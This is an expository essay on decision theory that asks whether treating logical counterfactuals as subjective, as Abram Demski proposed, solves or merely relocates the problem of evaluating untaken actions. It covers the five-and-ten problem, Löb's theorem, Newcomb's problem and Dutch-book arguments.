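# Do subjective counterfactuals solve the original problem of decision theory or only move it?

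## The problem of actions an agent will not take

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its options. An agent is anything that chooses between actions and prefers some outcomes to others, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. The usual rule is to maximize expected utility. For each action, the agent lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability if the agent takes that action, and adds up the products. It then chooses the action with the highest sum.

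In decision theory, an agent evaluates each action by calculating what to expect if it takes that action. An agent with five options takes only one, so the calculations for the other four concern events that never happen. The choice still depends on all five, because an action is best only in comparison with the others. A counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if something untrue were true. People use counterfactuals every day ("if I had left earlier, I would have caught the train") and rarely ask what makes one correct.

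Since about 2009, a loose group of researchers, many of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has worked on a case where everyday practice fails. The agent is a program that will produce exactly one action, and both its code and the workings of its world are open to inspection. The problem is to say what the consequences of the other actions would be. Some of these researchers now think this question needs no objective answer. Critics reply that this only moves the difficulty, and judging between them requires understanding the problem in its original form.

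### Why a fixed output causes trouble

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it. The game is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen, and he chooses well by looking for the input with the best output. Emmy lives inside the world she wants to improve and has no such function for her own actions. Her choice is a fact about the world, determined by the same processes as everything else, and she only ever observes the one choice she makes.

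Suppose that Emmy is a deterministic program and that her code, run on what she has seen, returns "left". The sentence "this code returns right" is then mathematically false, like "seven is an even number". A counterfactual whose "if" part contradicts logic or mathematics in this way is called a logical counterfactual, and two standard tools cannot handle it.

The conditional probability of B given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* notes that this definition applies only when A has a probability above zero. An agent that is certain it will go left gives "I go right" a probability of zero, so it divides zero by zero when it tries to calculate the value of going right.

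The other tool is the leading philosophical account of counterfactuals, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. On that account, a counterfactual is true when its "then" part holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which its "if" part holds. If no possible world fits the "if" part, the counterfactual is true by default. So "if this code returned right, Emmy would grow rich" and "if this code returned right, Emmy would be ruined" are both true, and nobody can use them to choose. Some philosophers add impossible worlds to the theory, but they must then explain which impossible worlds are most like ours. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019, revised August 2025), even philosophers who think that some counterfactuals with impossible "if" parts are false disagree about those whose "if" parts are logically impossible.

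The division by zero disappears if the agent is never quite certain of its own behavior, which is natural to assume of a real machine because hardware can fail. But the number that replaces it can be absurd. Suppose a program almost always goes left, and goes right only when a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits. If it goes right, it is probably broken, and broken machines tend to do badly. Going right therefore looks terrible, and the program keeps going left, even if the better prize is on the right. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) argues from a case of this kind that the probabilities are at fault because they describe what might lead the agent to take an action, which has no bearing on what the action would bring about.

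### The five-and-ten problem

The standard illustration is almost insultingly simple. An agent may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its world as two short programs, each with access to the code of both:

```
World U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5,  return 5

Agent A():
    search for some time for proofs of sentences of the form
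        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
        (x and y may each be 0, 5 or 10)
    if a proof turns up with x greater than y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

Given a long enough proof search, the agent takes the five, even though its design looks sensible. It takes the five only if it can prove that the five pays more. Since the five does not pay more, one would expect the agent to find no such proof and default to the ten.

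The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems that can express statements about their own proofs, as ordinary arithmetic can. For any sentence P, if such a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. With □ for "it is provable that", this reads □(□P → P) → □P. Even a sound system can therefore prove that a proof of P would make P true only when it can also prove P. Patrick LaVictoire, whose guide to the theorem is introduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), explains that the theorem comes up in this research because self-reference arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

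Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes 10, it gets 0". The argument runs as follows.

1. Assume that P has a proof.
2. The agent's search then reaches a proof with x = 5 and y = 0. Five is more than zero, so the agent returns 5.
3. Because the agent returns 5, the world pays 5, and the first half of P is true. The second half begins "if the agent takes 10", which is false. In formal logic an if-then sentence with a false "if" part is true whatever follows, so the second half is true as well.
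4. Hence, if P has a proof, P is true. Nothing in steps 1 to 3 goes beyond elementary facts about two short programs, so the formal system can prove this conclusion too.
5. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
6. The agent finds it and takes the five dollars.

The agent makes no error and proves nothing false. It takes the five because it has proved that taking the ten would bring nothing. That is true because the agent takes the five, but only in the logician's thin sense, in which an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. They use "spurious counterfactual" for the wider pattern in which an agent wrongly concludes that an option is bad, and so never tries it and never discovers the mistake. Searching longer doesn't help, because it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

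The code treats the two bills unequally, since a proof triggers taking the five and the ten is only the default. Demski and Garrabrant admit that this is a slight cheat. An agent could instead accept any proof about both actions and take whichever is better, but its choice would then depend on which proof it found first. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten here, but only because the honest proof is very short. Vladimir Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows that adding a long, pointless computation to the better branch of the world program lengthens the honest proof. The spurious proof doesn't involve that branch, so it stays as short as before and may now come first. Slepnev also built an agent that acts on any valid proof a helper program supplies, and a helper that uses Löb's theorem to lead it to the worse action, so checking that a proof is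 valid doesn't protect the agent.

The other suspicion concerns step 2. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, an online discussion, argues that the puzzle confuses the existence of a proof with this particular agent's finding it. The objection has some merit. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) works through the derivation line by line for an agent that compares the proven values of all its actions, and finds that it is valid only if the agent knows a good deal about the order of its own search. The agent must know, for instance, that it would find a proof of "if I take 10, I get 0" before a proof of any other value for taking the ten. Without some such condition, the same steps would also prove that the agent takes the ten, which is a contradiction. So five-and-ten defeats only those proof-based agents that have a certain kind of self-knowledge, though it is strange that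 a good reasoner should have to avoid knowing such things about itself.

One patch, which Benson-Tilsen credits to Vladimir Nesov, has the agent first check whether it can prove that it will not take some action. If it can, it takes that action at once, which would make the proof's conclusion false. A sound system never proves a falsehood, so no such proof exists and the spurious reasoning cannot begin. Researchers call this strategy "playing chicken with the universe". For the simple agents in the paper, Benson-Tilsen proved that only this strategy, or a search order that amounts to it, guarantees the best result. Benson-Tilsen still did not like the rule much, because it sabotages the agent's self-knowledge, the agent might delete it if it could rewrite its own code, and it does not carry over neatly to agents that reason with probabilities.

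### Newcomb's problem and the two main theories

Philosophers had been arguing about the "if" in expected utility long before anyone wrote such programs, mostly over a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it foresaw that the agent would take only that one, and has left it empty otherwise. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the action with the highest conditional expectation, that is, the value it expects on learning that it takes the action. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, that is $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both, so the follower of EDT takes one. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent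 to choose by what its action would cause. The money is already in place, nothing the agent does now can alter it, and both boxes always hold $1,000 more than one. The follower of CDT takes both. (Some writers in this debate, Abram Demski among them, use "CDT" for any theory that chooses by counterfactuals of whatever kind.)

Neither EDT nor CDT settles the case of the known program. EDT either has to divide by zero or judges the action by what happens when a cosmic ray causes it. CDT, in the form that Soares and Fallenstein examine, needs a causal diagram in which the agent's action is a single point. It cuts that point off from its causes, sets it to each action in turn, and reads off the effects. A full description of a computer contains transistors but no such point, and nobody has a general rule for adding one. Even when the diagram is given, the cut removes too many connections. Suppose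 two identical programs play a game in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. If p is the probability that the other program cooperates, CDT values cooperation at 2p and defection at 2p + 1, so both programs defect and get 1. This calculation includes outcomes in which the programs act differently, which is impossible because they are identical.

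### Two tools: logical induction and exploration

One idea that recurs in attempts to do better is logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method, which works like a stock market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, the price of the share is the statement's probability, and the prices must be such that no efficient trading program with limited losses can make unlimited profits. For example, the market's prices come to give a probability of about 10 percent to the claim that some far-off digit of π is a 7, if no quick way to predict the digit exists. This is useful for decision theory because an agent can know its own code and still be unsure what the code will return, so conditional expectations exist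 for every action it is weighing. Those expectations may not be sensible, however. *Logical Induction* leaves open how the method would handle questions about what would follow if an algorithm returned something that it does not return.

Exploration means taking an action that does not currently look best, to learn what it yields. In the simplest version, the agent takes each action with some small probability, whatever its current estimates. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat the result as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. An agent that plays five-and-ten many times while exploring will eventually take the ten and see ten dollars. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate one drawback with an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's code. A single theft that the interviewer cannot predict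 might pay well, but a habit of theft would lose the applicant the job, and exploration teaches the applicant only about the single theft. Another drawback is that some actions are traps, which do damage nobody can undo. Demski remarks in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that an agent that must try everything will eventually press a button that destroys the world.

### What the original problem asked for

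Soares and Fallenstein wanted to define the best action precisely, through a procedure that takes a description of a world and of an agent within it and identifies the best action available to that agent. The procedure was meant to show that somebody understood what "the best action" means, and they did not expect anyone to run it. They reasoned that people who cannot state this in theory are in no position to build approximations to it.

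Their own best candidate shows how far off this was. It searches for proofs that a given choice leads to a given outcome, starting with the best outcome. It can fail on a trivial program that always outputs "Low", in a world that pays 3 for "High", 2 for "Medium" and 1 for "Low". Arithmetic proves that the program never outputs "Medium", so the assumption that it does implies anything, including a payoff of 3. The procedure may therefore name "Medium" as the program's best choice. The same flaw makes an untaken action look worthless in five-and-ten.

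Demski and Garrabrant observe that the right counterfactuals seem easy to write down from outside the problem. Whoever sets the puzzle describes a world with the agent left out, then tries different agents in the gap, and most of the task is separating the agent from the world. The agent inside cannot do this because it cannot observe how its payoff depends on its action. To the suggestion that counterfactuals are subjective, "invented by the agent", they reply that this "doesn't dissolve the mystery", since intelligent agents in the real world do something when they decide, and nobody can yet say what it is. Humans offered five or ten dollars take the ten, even though they may give a silly answer ("I'd have to be blind!") when asked what would happen if they took the five.

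The original problem thus contains three separate demands.

1. **A definition.** For a known program in a known world, what are the consequences of each action, including those it will not take?
2. **A method.** How can an agent inside the world compute those consequences, or learn them?
3. **An assurance.** Why should one expect an agent that chooses by them to do well, including in situations that its designers did not foresee?

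Defining good decisions, finding a method for making them, and gaining assurance that the method works are separate problems. A definition may be impossible to compute, and the program in the cosmic-ray example has a method that leads to bad decisions. Soares and Fallenstein insisted on assurance because tests alone can mislead. They cite an experiment in which an evolutionary search, meant to produce an oscillating circuit, instead turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

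The assurance also depends on the definition more than one might expect. In the game between identical programs, a follower of CDT might learn that someone is about to copy it and set it against the copy. Before the copying, it sees that a change to its own code would carry over to the copy, so it rewrites itself to cooperate and gets 2. If it can rewrite itself only afterwards, it sees no causal link between the two programs, leaves its code alone, and gets 1. Its goals are the same at both times and only its counterfactuals differ. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that goals determine which action is best only in combination with a way of forming counterfactuals. Anyone who wants to show that a set of counterfactuals leads to good decisions therefore has to say which counterfactuals are used to judge those decisions.

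Researchers have disagreed about how serious this problem is. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) proposes that an agent choose as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, which requires logical counterfactuals for every choice. The paper concedes that it has no satisfactory account of these, but treats the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, since human brains evidently manage with rough rules. Soares and Fallenstein were less confident, and allowed that it might be meaningless to ask which laws of logic would fail if a program returned something other than what it does return.

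Demski proposes that an agent can rationally hold a very wide range of counterfactual beliefs, and that a theory should only constrain them, as probability theory constrains degrees of belief. The objection is that an agent must still get its counterfactuals from somewhere and needs grounds to trust the choices they lead to, so the old problem returns as the question of which permitted counterfactuals to have.

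## The case for treating counterfactuals as subjective

Demski and Garrabrant were unimpressed by the idea that agents simply invent their counterfactuals. Two years later, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (April 2021), Demski defended a version of it and called the whole problem "mostly settled", provided some mathematics worked out.

Demski's change of mind owed much to Sam Eisenstat, a fellow researcher. Eisenstat had been recommending counterfactuals as the solution to Troll Bridge, a puzzle in which an agent that relies on conditional expectations refuses to cross a bridge that is in fact safe. For a long time Demski thought this was a poor recommendation, because nobody could say which counterfactuals were correct. Demski eventually realized that Eisenstat saw counterfactuals as a more general framework for describing choices, one that allows the reasoning people find sensible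 but need not supply a single correct set of answers.

### The analogy with probability

Suppose one forecaster gives rain tomorrow a probability of 30 percent and another gives it 70 percent. Neither is irrational merely because they disagree. But a forecaster who gives rain 70 percent and no rain 50 percent has made a mistake whether or not it rains. Suppose this forecaster treats those numbers as fair prices for two tickets, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker can then sell the forecaster both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the forecaster is certain to lose 20 cents. A set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together guarantee a loss is called a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey, in an essay published in 1931, and Bruno de Finetti, in 1937, used such bets to argue for the laws of probability.

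Demski argues that probability theory succeeded because its inventors left beliefs up to each believer and looked for coherence constraints, such as the rule that the probability of "not A" is one minus the probability of A, instead of trying to work out the objectively correct beliefs for every situation. Statisticians still argue about what beliefs an agent should start with before it sees any evidence, but the theory could be developed without settling that question. Demski thinks researchers studying logical counterfactuals made a mistake by looking for the correct procedure instead of similar constraints.

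Treating counterfactuals as subjective answers the original problem better than the word "subjective" suggests. Like probability theory, it does not let an agent believe whatever it likes. People use probabilities without first defining the true probability of rain, so anyone who insists on a definition of true counterfactuals has to explain why one is needed. Logical induction is a closely related precedent. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their condition on market prices strongly resembles the no-Dutch-book conditions of Ramsey and de Finetti, and they derived many good properties from it without specifying the right price for an unproved statement.

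The logic of counterfactuals also leaves room for choice. The Stalnaker–Lewis account relies on an ordering of possible worlds by their closeness to ours. Philosophers argue over general principles of counterfactual reasoning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* explains that many of these correspond to constraints on the ordering. Accepting such a principle rules out some orderings but leaves a great many to choose from.

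### Learned, constructed or perspectival

Researchers who give up on an objective definition disagree about what replaces it. Eisenstat and Demski treat counterfactuals as beliefs that an agent learns. The agent starts with opinions about what its actions would bring about, acts on them, and revises them after seeing what happens. The theorist must then prove that, under stated conditions, this process ends with counterfactuals that match the real consequences of actions. Demski regards such a proof as the reason to trust counterfactual reasoning.

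Chris Leong, who has written on the same forums, reached a related view in 2019 by asking where counterfactuals could be found. Given the exact state of the universe and of an agent in it, the agent can make only one decision, so people construct its other "possible" decisions. Leong compares asking what counterfactuals really are to the puzzle of the Ship of Theseus, whose owners replace every plank over the years. Whether it remains the same ship depends on a definition that people choose for their own purposes, and someone who wants the true answer has misunderstood the question. Leong prefers to ask which definitions of a counterfactual are useful, and for what, while allowing that some are more natural than others.

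In *Counterfactuals as a matter of Social Convention* (2019), Leong applied this to the wording of Newcomb's problem. "The first box always contains $1000" seems to cover every choice the agent might make, while "The first box contains $1000" may describe only what is actually there. Descriptions of the predictor are ambiguous in the same way. When readers are told the predictor is perfect, they assume it would be right whatever the agent did. But if an infallible source tells the agent that the predictor will get this choice right, the agent may have learned only about the choice it will in fact make. Readers fill such gaps by habit, for example by assuming that the rules of a game stay fixed whatever the player does. Leong suggests that some apparent problems about counterfactuals are ambiguities about which statements the author meant to hold fixed.

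That warning is useful for puzzles, but it is less help to a program deciding what to do in its own world, because the program has no wording to interpret. Leong saw this difficulty and asked how good decisions could be a matter of convention. Demski firmly separates counterfactuals in speech from counterfactuals for planning. Philosophers who study the first kind are trying to make sense of how people talk, and "if it had rained, we would not have come" can be read as a report of what one would have expected at an earlier time. Counterfactuals for planning have to meet other requirements, since an agent acts on them.

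Leong also tried to show how an agent might compare logically impossible options, by treating each one as a data structure from which the agent reads off a value. For example, a record might list a mouse as alive and a cat as both alive and dead. By ordinary logic, the contradiction about the cat implies everything, including that the mouse is dead, but a program that looks up the entry for the mouse finds only "alive". This stops the contradiction from spreading, but it doesn't explain why an agent should want the option whose record has the highest value. Leong admitted to having no very good answer yet, and without one the constructed version doesn't establish how the agent should choose.

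In a friendly response to Leong, Demski wrote that counterfactuals have coherence constraints and that "constructed rather than real" may describe them better than "subjective" does. Demski compared them to utility functions. People's actual preferences are far messier than a utility function, but anyone who tries to work out what they would want on reflection finds utility functions convenient and hard to avoid. Counterfactuals might be a similar invention, which people keep because it helps them think and would drop if something better came along.

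The philosopher Huw Price starts from the standpoint of someone who is deliberating. Causes and good means usually go together. Roughly, A causes B just when someone who wanted B would, other things being equal, have reason to do A to get it. Price asks which explains the other. If calling A a cause of B expresses how things look to an agent considering whether to do A, Price argues, then causal decision theory either agrees completely with evidential decision theory or has to give way to it where they differ, depending on how one uses the word "cause". If causation instead has nothing to do with agents, it is mysterious why it should govern what they do. Price supports both halves of the dilemma by comparing causation to objective chance, which also seems to matter to us because it guides belief and action.

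Price's view leaves less to individual taste than Leong's or Demski's, since everyone who deliberates has the same kind of standpoint. It also suggests that what an agent expects from causing something should match what it expects on learning that it has acted. Demski reached nearly the same constraint by considering bets.

### The minimal constraint

Demski begins with a much weaker one. Write C(A|B) for "if B were the case, A would be the case". The constraint is

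C(A|B) and B together imply A.

If the agent believes that taking the ten would bring it ten dollars, and it takes the ten, it must either get ten dollars or give up the belief. More generally, if a counterfactual's condition comes true, its predicted outcome must too. In terms of possible worlds, no other world may be closer to ours than ours is to itself. Demski values this constraint because it lets an agent test a belief about an action, and possibly refute it, by taking the action.

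But the agent cannot take every action, and the constraint doesn't apply to the actions it doesn't take. The agent that takes the five never checks its belief that taking the ten would get it nothing, so the spurious counterfactual that made the original problem difficult passes the minimal test.

It seems natural to add more rules, such as requiring that if B were the case, exactly one of A and "not A" would be the case. Demski warns against adding many such rules, because an agent that knows it will not do B could soon derive a contradiction from them. This is how logical counterfactuals became undefinable.

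It is also unclear what sort of thing C(A|B) is. One reader of Demski's post asked whether it should be a sentence, which can form part of longer sentences, or just a number, the probability that A would be the case if B were. Demski had hoped to treat the two as interchangeable and then recalled a well-known obstacle to doing this with ordinary conditionals. Suppose that the probability of the sentence "if A then B" always equals P(B|A), the probability of B given A, however the agent's beliefs change. Splitting the first probability according to whether B is true gives

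P(if A then B) = P(B|A and B) × P(B) + P(B|A and not B) × P(not B) = 1 × P(B) + 0 × P(not B) = P(B).

So P(B|A) would equal P(B) for every A and B, and nothing could be evidence for anything else. Demski conceded that the parallel hope for counterfactuals was "possibly deranged". This does not defeat the project, because an agent can choose between actions using the numbers alone, but it does show that the theory was still at an early stage.

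### A permissive theory and a Dutch book against it

The theory Demski calls "Permissive CDT" adds almost nothing to the minimal constraint. Here "CDT" covers choice by any kind of counterfactual. The agent takes whatever action looks best counterfactually. It does not play chicken with the universe and is not forced to explore. It experiments only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by experimenting, so it can avoid pressing a button that it suspects would destroy the world. Any further rules must be weak enough to let an agent rationally take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

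Demski set out this theory in order to reject it. The objection is a Dutch book that works whenever an agent gives an action some probability and its counterfactual expectation for that action differs from its conditional expectation. The improved form of the argument follows, with illustrative numbers.

In a scaled-down version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing, and the predictor is perfect. The agent judges its actions by what they physically cause. While still deliberating, it thinks it 10 percent likely that it will take only the opaque box, and therefore 10 percent likely that the $10 is there. Its counterfactual expectation for taking only that box is 10 percent of $10, or $1. Its conditional expectation is $10, because if it learned that it takes only that box, it would be sure the $10 was inside.

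1. Before the agent decides, a bookmaker offers it a certificate. If the agent takes one box, the certificate pays whatever is in the box minus $1. If the agent takes both boxes, the certificate pays nothing.
2. Buying the certificate is not part of the choice between the boxes, so the agent values it by its ordinary beliefs. There is a 10 percent chance that it takes one box, and in that case it expects the certificate to pay $9. The certificate is worth 90 cents to it, and it gladly pays 50.
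3. As the agent chooses between the boxes, the bookmaker offers to buy the certificate back for 25 cents. The sale is now part of the choice, so the agent evaluates it counterfactually. If it took one box, it would expect to find $1, and the certificate would pay $1 minus $1, which is nothing. If it took both boxes, the certificate would also pay nothing.
4. Whichever boxes it prefers, the agent would rather have 25 cents than a worthless certificate. It sells, and has lost 25 cents for certain.

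The same trick works in general. Let p be the probability of the action, E its conditional expectation and K its counterfactual expectation. The bookmaker sells a certificate that pays the actual result minus K if E is greater than K, and K minus the actual result if E is less than K. Beforehand, the agent will pay up to p × |E − K| for the certificate. During the choice, it thinks the certificate is worth zero. The bookmaker doesn't need to know what the agent will do, and uses only p, E and K, which the agent also knows.

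Demski concludes that the two expectations must be equal for any action with positive probability. Eisenstat, who had favored something like the permissive theory, came to agree.

### How strong the betting argument is

An agent that knows it will sell the certificate at a loss can decline to buy it. Demski's earlier version, *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019), blocks this defense by reversing the order of the trades. It uses the Death in Damascus puzzle, in which a traveler can stay or run, and Death has predicted where the traveler will be tomorrow and will be waiting there. A causal agent in the traveler's position is equally likely to do either and thinks that each would give it a 50 percent chance of survival, although it will die wherever it goes. When the agent chooses, the bookmaker also sells it a bet that costs 1 unit and pays 3 if it lives. By its causal reckoning, the bet gains half a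 unit on average. Once it has acted, its ordinary beliefs imply that it will die, so it accepts half a unit in return for a promise to pay 3 if it lives. The two payments of 3 cancel, and the agent has lost half a unit. The bookmaker makes the second offer whether or not the agent accepted the first, so even an agent that foresees the second offer thinks the first bet is worth taking.

A correspondent of Demski's found a weakness in that version, using the case of the program that goes right only when a cosmic ray has damaged it. A bet generous enough to tempt the program to go right also gives it a sensible reason to do so. Going right is then no longer a sign of damage, and the two expectations no longer differ in the way the bookmaker wanted to exploit. Demski replied that the bookmaker should keep the bets too small to affect the choice. The certificate in the improved version meets this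 requirement, because the agent thinks it worthless at the moment of decision and so has no reason to let it influence the choice.

A more serious limitation is that the argument applies only to actions the agent gives a positive probability. In the Newcomb example, the agent would pay at most 90 cents when it gave one-boxing a 10 percent chance. If the chance were one in a million, it would pay at most about a thousandth of a cent, and at zero it would pay nothing. Demski accepts that for an agent that knows what it will do, the argument shows only that the two expectations must agree about that one action. He answers that realistic agents are rarely certain of their choices, and that a theory of rational choice should give good advice to uncertain agents too. Both replies are reasonable. But the original problem was hardest for an agent that has worked out that it will go left and asks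 what would happen if it went right, and the Dutch book does not constrain that agent's answer.

In a textbook Dutch book, the bookmaker stands outside the world and its offers affect only the agent's wallet. The agents in this debate are part of the world they reason about, and so are any bookmakers they meet. One reader told Demski that this made the argument less than decisive. Demski called that a sensible position, similar to Garrabrant's, and did not claim that the bets alone should convince anyone. Demski defended using such bets on the grounds that one can do a lot with ordinary probabilistic reasoning before having to question so many of its assumptions. Another commenter asked why an agent should care about losing to traders it could never trade with. Demski granted that this was a weakness and said a formal link to more practical standards would be welcome, but added that Dutch-book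 thinking keeps leading to principles that look right on other grounds.

The argument also depends on how the agent evaluates the offers themselves, which matters for whether the problem has only moved. An agent that believed accepting the certificate would cause a catastrophe would refuse it, and the bookmaker could do nothing. Demski acknowledges assuming "reasonable counterfactual evaluations" of the bets, and notes that ordinary Dutch books also ignore the possibility that a bet changes what it is about. The comparison is fair, but probability theorists who use Dutch books to constrain beliefs about rain can take the agent's view of the betting for granted. Demski is constraining counterfactuals, and so must assume that some of the agent's counterfactuals are already in order.

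Philosophers also disagree about Dutch books whose bets are offered at different times. Anna Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, counts an agent as incoherent only if it would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. The classic arguments for the probability axioms succeed by that test, but the argument for Reflection, the principle that today's beliefs should match the beliefs one expects to have later, fails. Demski's bets are also offered at two different times, so they do not automatically carry the same authority as the classic ones. Demski defends the argument on the grounds that the agent learns nothing between the two offers, and that even if it did learn which action it was taking, it would sell the certificate in every case and should have foreseen this.

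Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, argue independently against ordinary causal decision theory (CDT). They describe a single choice in which an agent that follows CDT loses money on average, and then extend it to a Dutch book over time. The single choice avoids the worry about bets at different moments, though an average loss makes a weaker argument than a certain one. Their target is narrower than Demski's, which includes every way of forming counterfactuals. Together, these arguments make a persuasive case that an uncertain agent should be suspicious of any gap between its two expectations, but they do not establish where those expectations should come from.

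### Equal, but not by definition

If the two expectations have to be equal, the obvious response is to drop counterfactuals and use conditional expectations. Demski calls the idea behind this the inferential theory, which says that you find out what an action would bring about by adding it to what you know and seeing what follows. EDT does this with probabilities, and proof-based agents can do it by treating the action as an extra axiom. Demski reads Jessica Taylor's proposals as combining this theory with a subjective one. He thinks the inferential theory is probably wrong too, because almost any form of it fails Troll Bridge.

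Demski instead wants a restrictive theory, in which the agent keeps counterfactual expectations as separate beliefs and does not calculate them from conditional ones. Extra constraints should ensure that the two come to agree in practice, at least where the agent gets good feedback about results. But they must still be able to differ within a hypothetical argument, so that proving an action leads to disaster does not automatically settle what the agent thinks would happen if it took that action.

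Demski asks why an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations would agree if no rule requires it. The suggested answer is experience. If the two keep differing for an action, the agent has a reason to try the action and find out which is right, provided that it cares enough about the future and does not fear a trap. In the simplest example, both kinds of expectation are 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying put, and no bookmaker can exploit the agent. This shows that such an agent is possible, but Demski stipulated the agreement, and the theory still has to explain how an agent would arrive at it.

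*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) uses the same distinction and presents the subjective theory as a way to cross the bridge. It lists the minimal constraint under the inferential theory, whereas Demski introduces it with the permissive theory. The difference is small because either kind of theory can satisfy the constraint.

### The unfinished mathematics

Demski used "mostly settled" to describe the overall picture: counterfactuals are subjective, they should match conditional expectations in real situations, and agents should not compute them from those expectations. In the same post, Demski acknowledged that the theory itself did not exist and listed the missing parts as work that others could begin.

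- **The constraints.** Nobody had written down rules strong enough to bring the two expectations together and weak enough to get an agent across Troll Bridge.
- **A learning theory.** This would prove when an agent's counterfactuals come to reflect what its actions really do. Demski expected it to need an assumption that there are no traps, or that the agent is confident there are none, as well as good feedback about how much each outcome is worth. The permissive theory would probably also have to exclude Newcomb-like problems, because in a repeated version its agent may never learn that one box pays better.
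- **A tiling theory.** This would show when an agent is content to keep its way of choosing, or to build successors that share it, where a dissatisfied agent would rewrite itself.

Demski had an idea for the constraints. A normal bet on A, conditional on B, combines a bet on "A and B" with a bet on "not B", which refunds the buyer if B is false. In a logical-induction market, a proof that B implies A immediately makes any bet on "B and not A" worthless, so the conditional probability of "not A" drops to zero even if the agent never does B. Demski suggested selling the two parts as a single contract that traders could not split. A trader who relied on the proof would then profit from it only if B actually happened, and the proof alone would not determine the price. The proposal gives up the usual definition of conditional probability as a ratio, even when there is no division by zero. Demski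 called this radical and conceded in the discussion that the contract sounded like "a huge hack".

Even complete success would leave two large subjects open. Demski thought that this account might be all there is to know about counterfactuals for the purposes of decision theory, but that it would still remain to work out how several agents should reason about one another, and whether an agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before it knew what it now knows. Demski had earlier described the equality of the two expectations as almost the most boring answer, since it leaves most of the interesting work in the question of how agents should use their counterfactuals. The critic and the defender therefore agree that something has moved. Demski regards the move as progress because it separates a question that may have a short answer from others that do not.

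Readers later asked what had happened to the program. One of them outlined a theory of logical counterfactuals that was meant to avoid the Dutch book, cross Troll Bridge and run efficiently on toy problems. That reader acknowledged that it lacked a learning theory and a tiling theory, the parts that would give an agent reason to trust it.

On January 27, 2026, a commenter brought up Demski's post in *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct*, a discussion of the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. The discussion includes a table of researchers' positions that a participant had Claude compile. The table lists Demski under "not solved", based on a quotation from 2018 and one from 2021, in which Demski reports having no concrete construction. These quotations cannot show what Demski thought in 2026.

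Another participant pointed to MUPI, a newer theory of agents that tries to do without logical counterfactuals. A MUPI agent treats whole universes, itself included, as programs, and is unsure which universe it inhabits and which policy it is running. When it considers an action, it updates its beliefs as though it had learned that it takes the action, so it becomes more confident in universes where it does. It can then use ordinary conditional probabilities to take account of agents that resemble it, as functional decision theory intends. In Demski's terms, MUPI is an inferential theory. Demski's objection from Troll Bridge applies to agents that become certain of a statement once they have proved it, so whether a MUPI agent would fail there depends on how closely its beliefs about its own program follow what it can prove.

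## The case that the problem has only been moved

Under Demski's permissive theory, an agent that takes the ten dollars is rational, and so is one that takes the five because it believes the ten would get it nothing. A designer still needs to know which one to build, and that is very close to the question Soares and Fallenstein were asking.

### The objection in steps

The complaint is easier to assess as a numbered argument.

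1. The original problem asks which counterfactuals an agent should use, so that choosing by them gives good decisions.
2. The subjective theory permits many sets of counterfactuals. Some of them lead to good decisions and some to bad ones.
3. An agent has to act on one set, so something must select it. The selector may be the beliefs the agent starts with (its prior), the rule by which it learns, or a convention among the people who describe its situation.
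4. The agent decides well only if the selector picks a set that leads to good decisions, and nobody can recognize such a selector without already knowing which counterfactuals are good.
5. Choosing the selector is therefore the original problem again.

Leong disputes premise 1 if it means that one set of counterfactuals is the true one. As worded, though, the premise requires only a set that serves the agent well, and Leong also wants to know which definitions are useful. Price would dispute premise 2, because a standpoint that all deliberators share leaves much less to choose. Demski grants premise 2 for the permissive theory. The restrictive theory is an attempt to weaken that premise by adding constraints until the permitted sets agree about the actions that agents actually try. Nobody in the debate seems to deny premise 3, that something must select the set.

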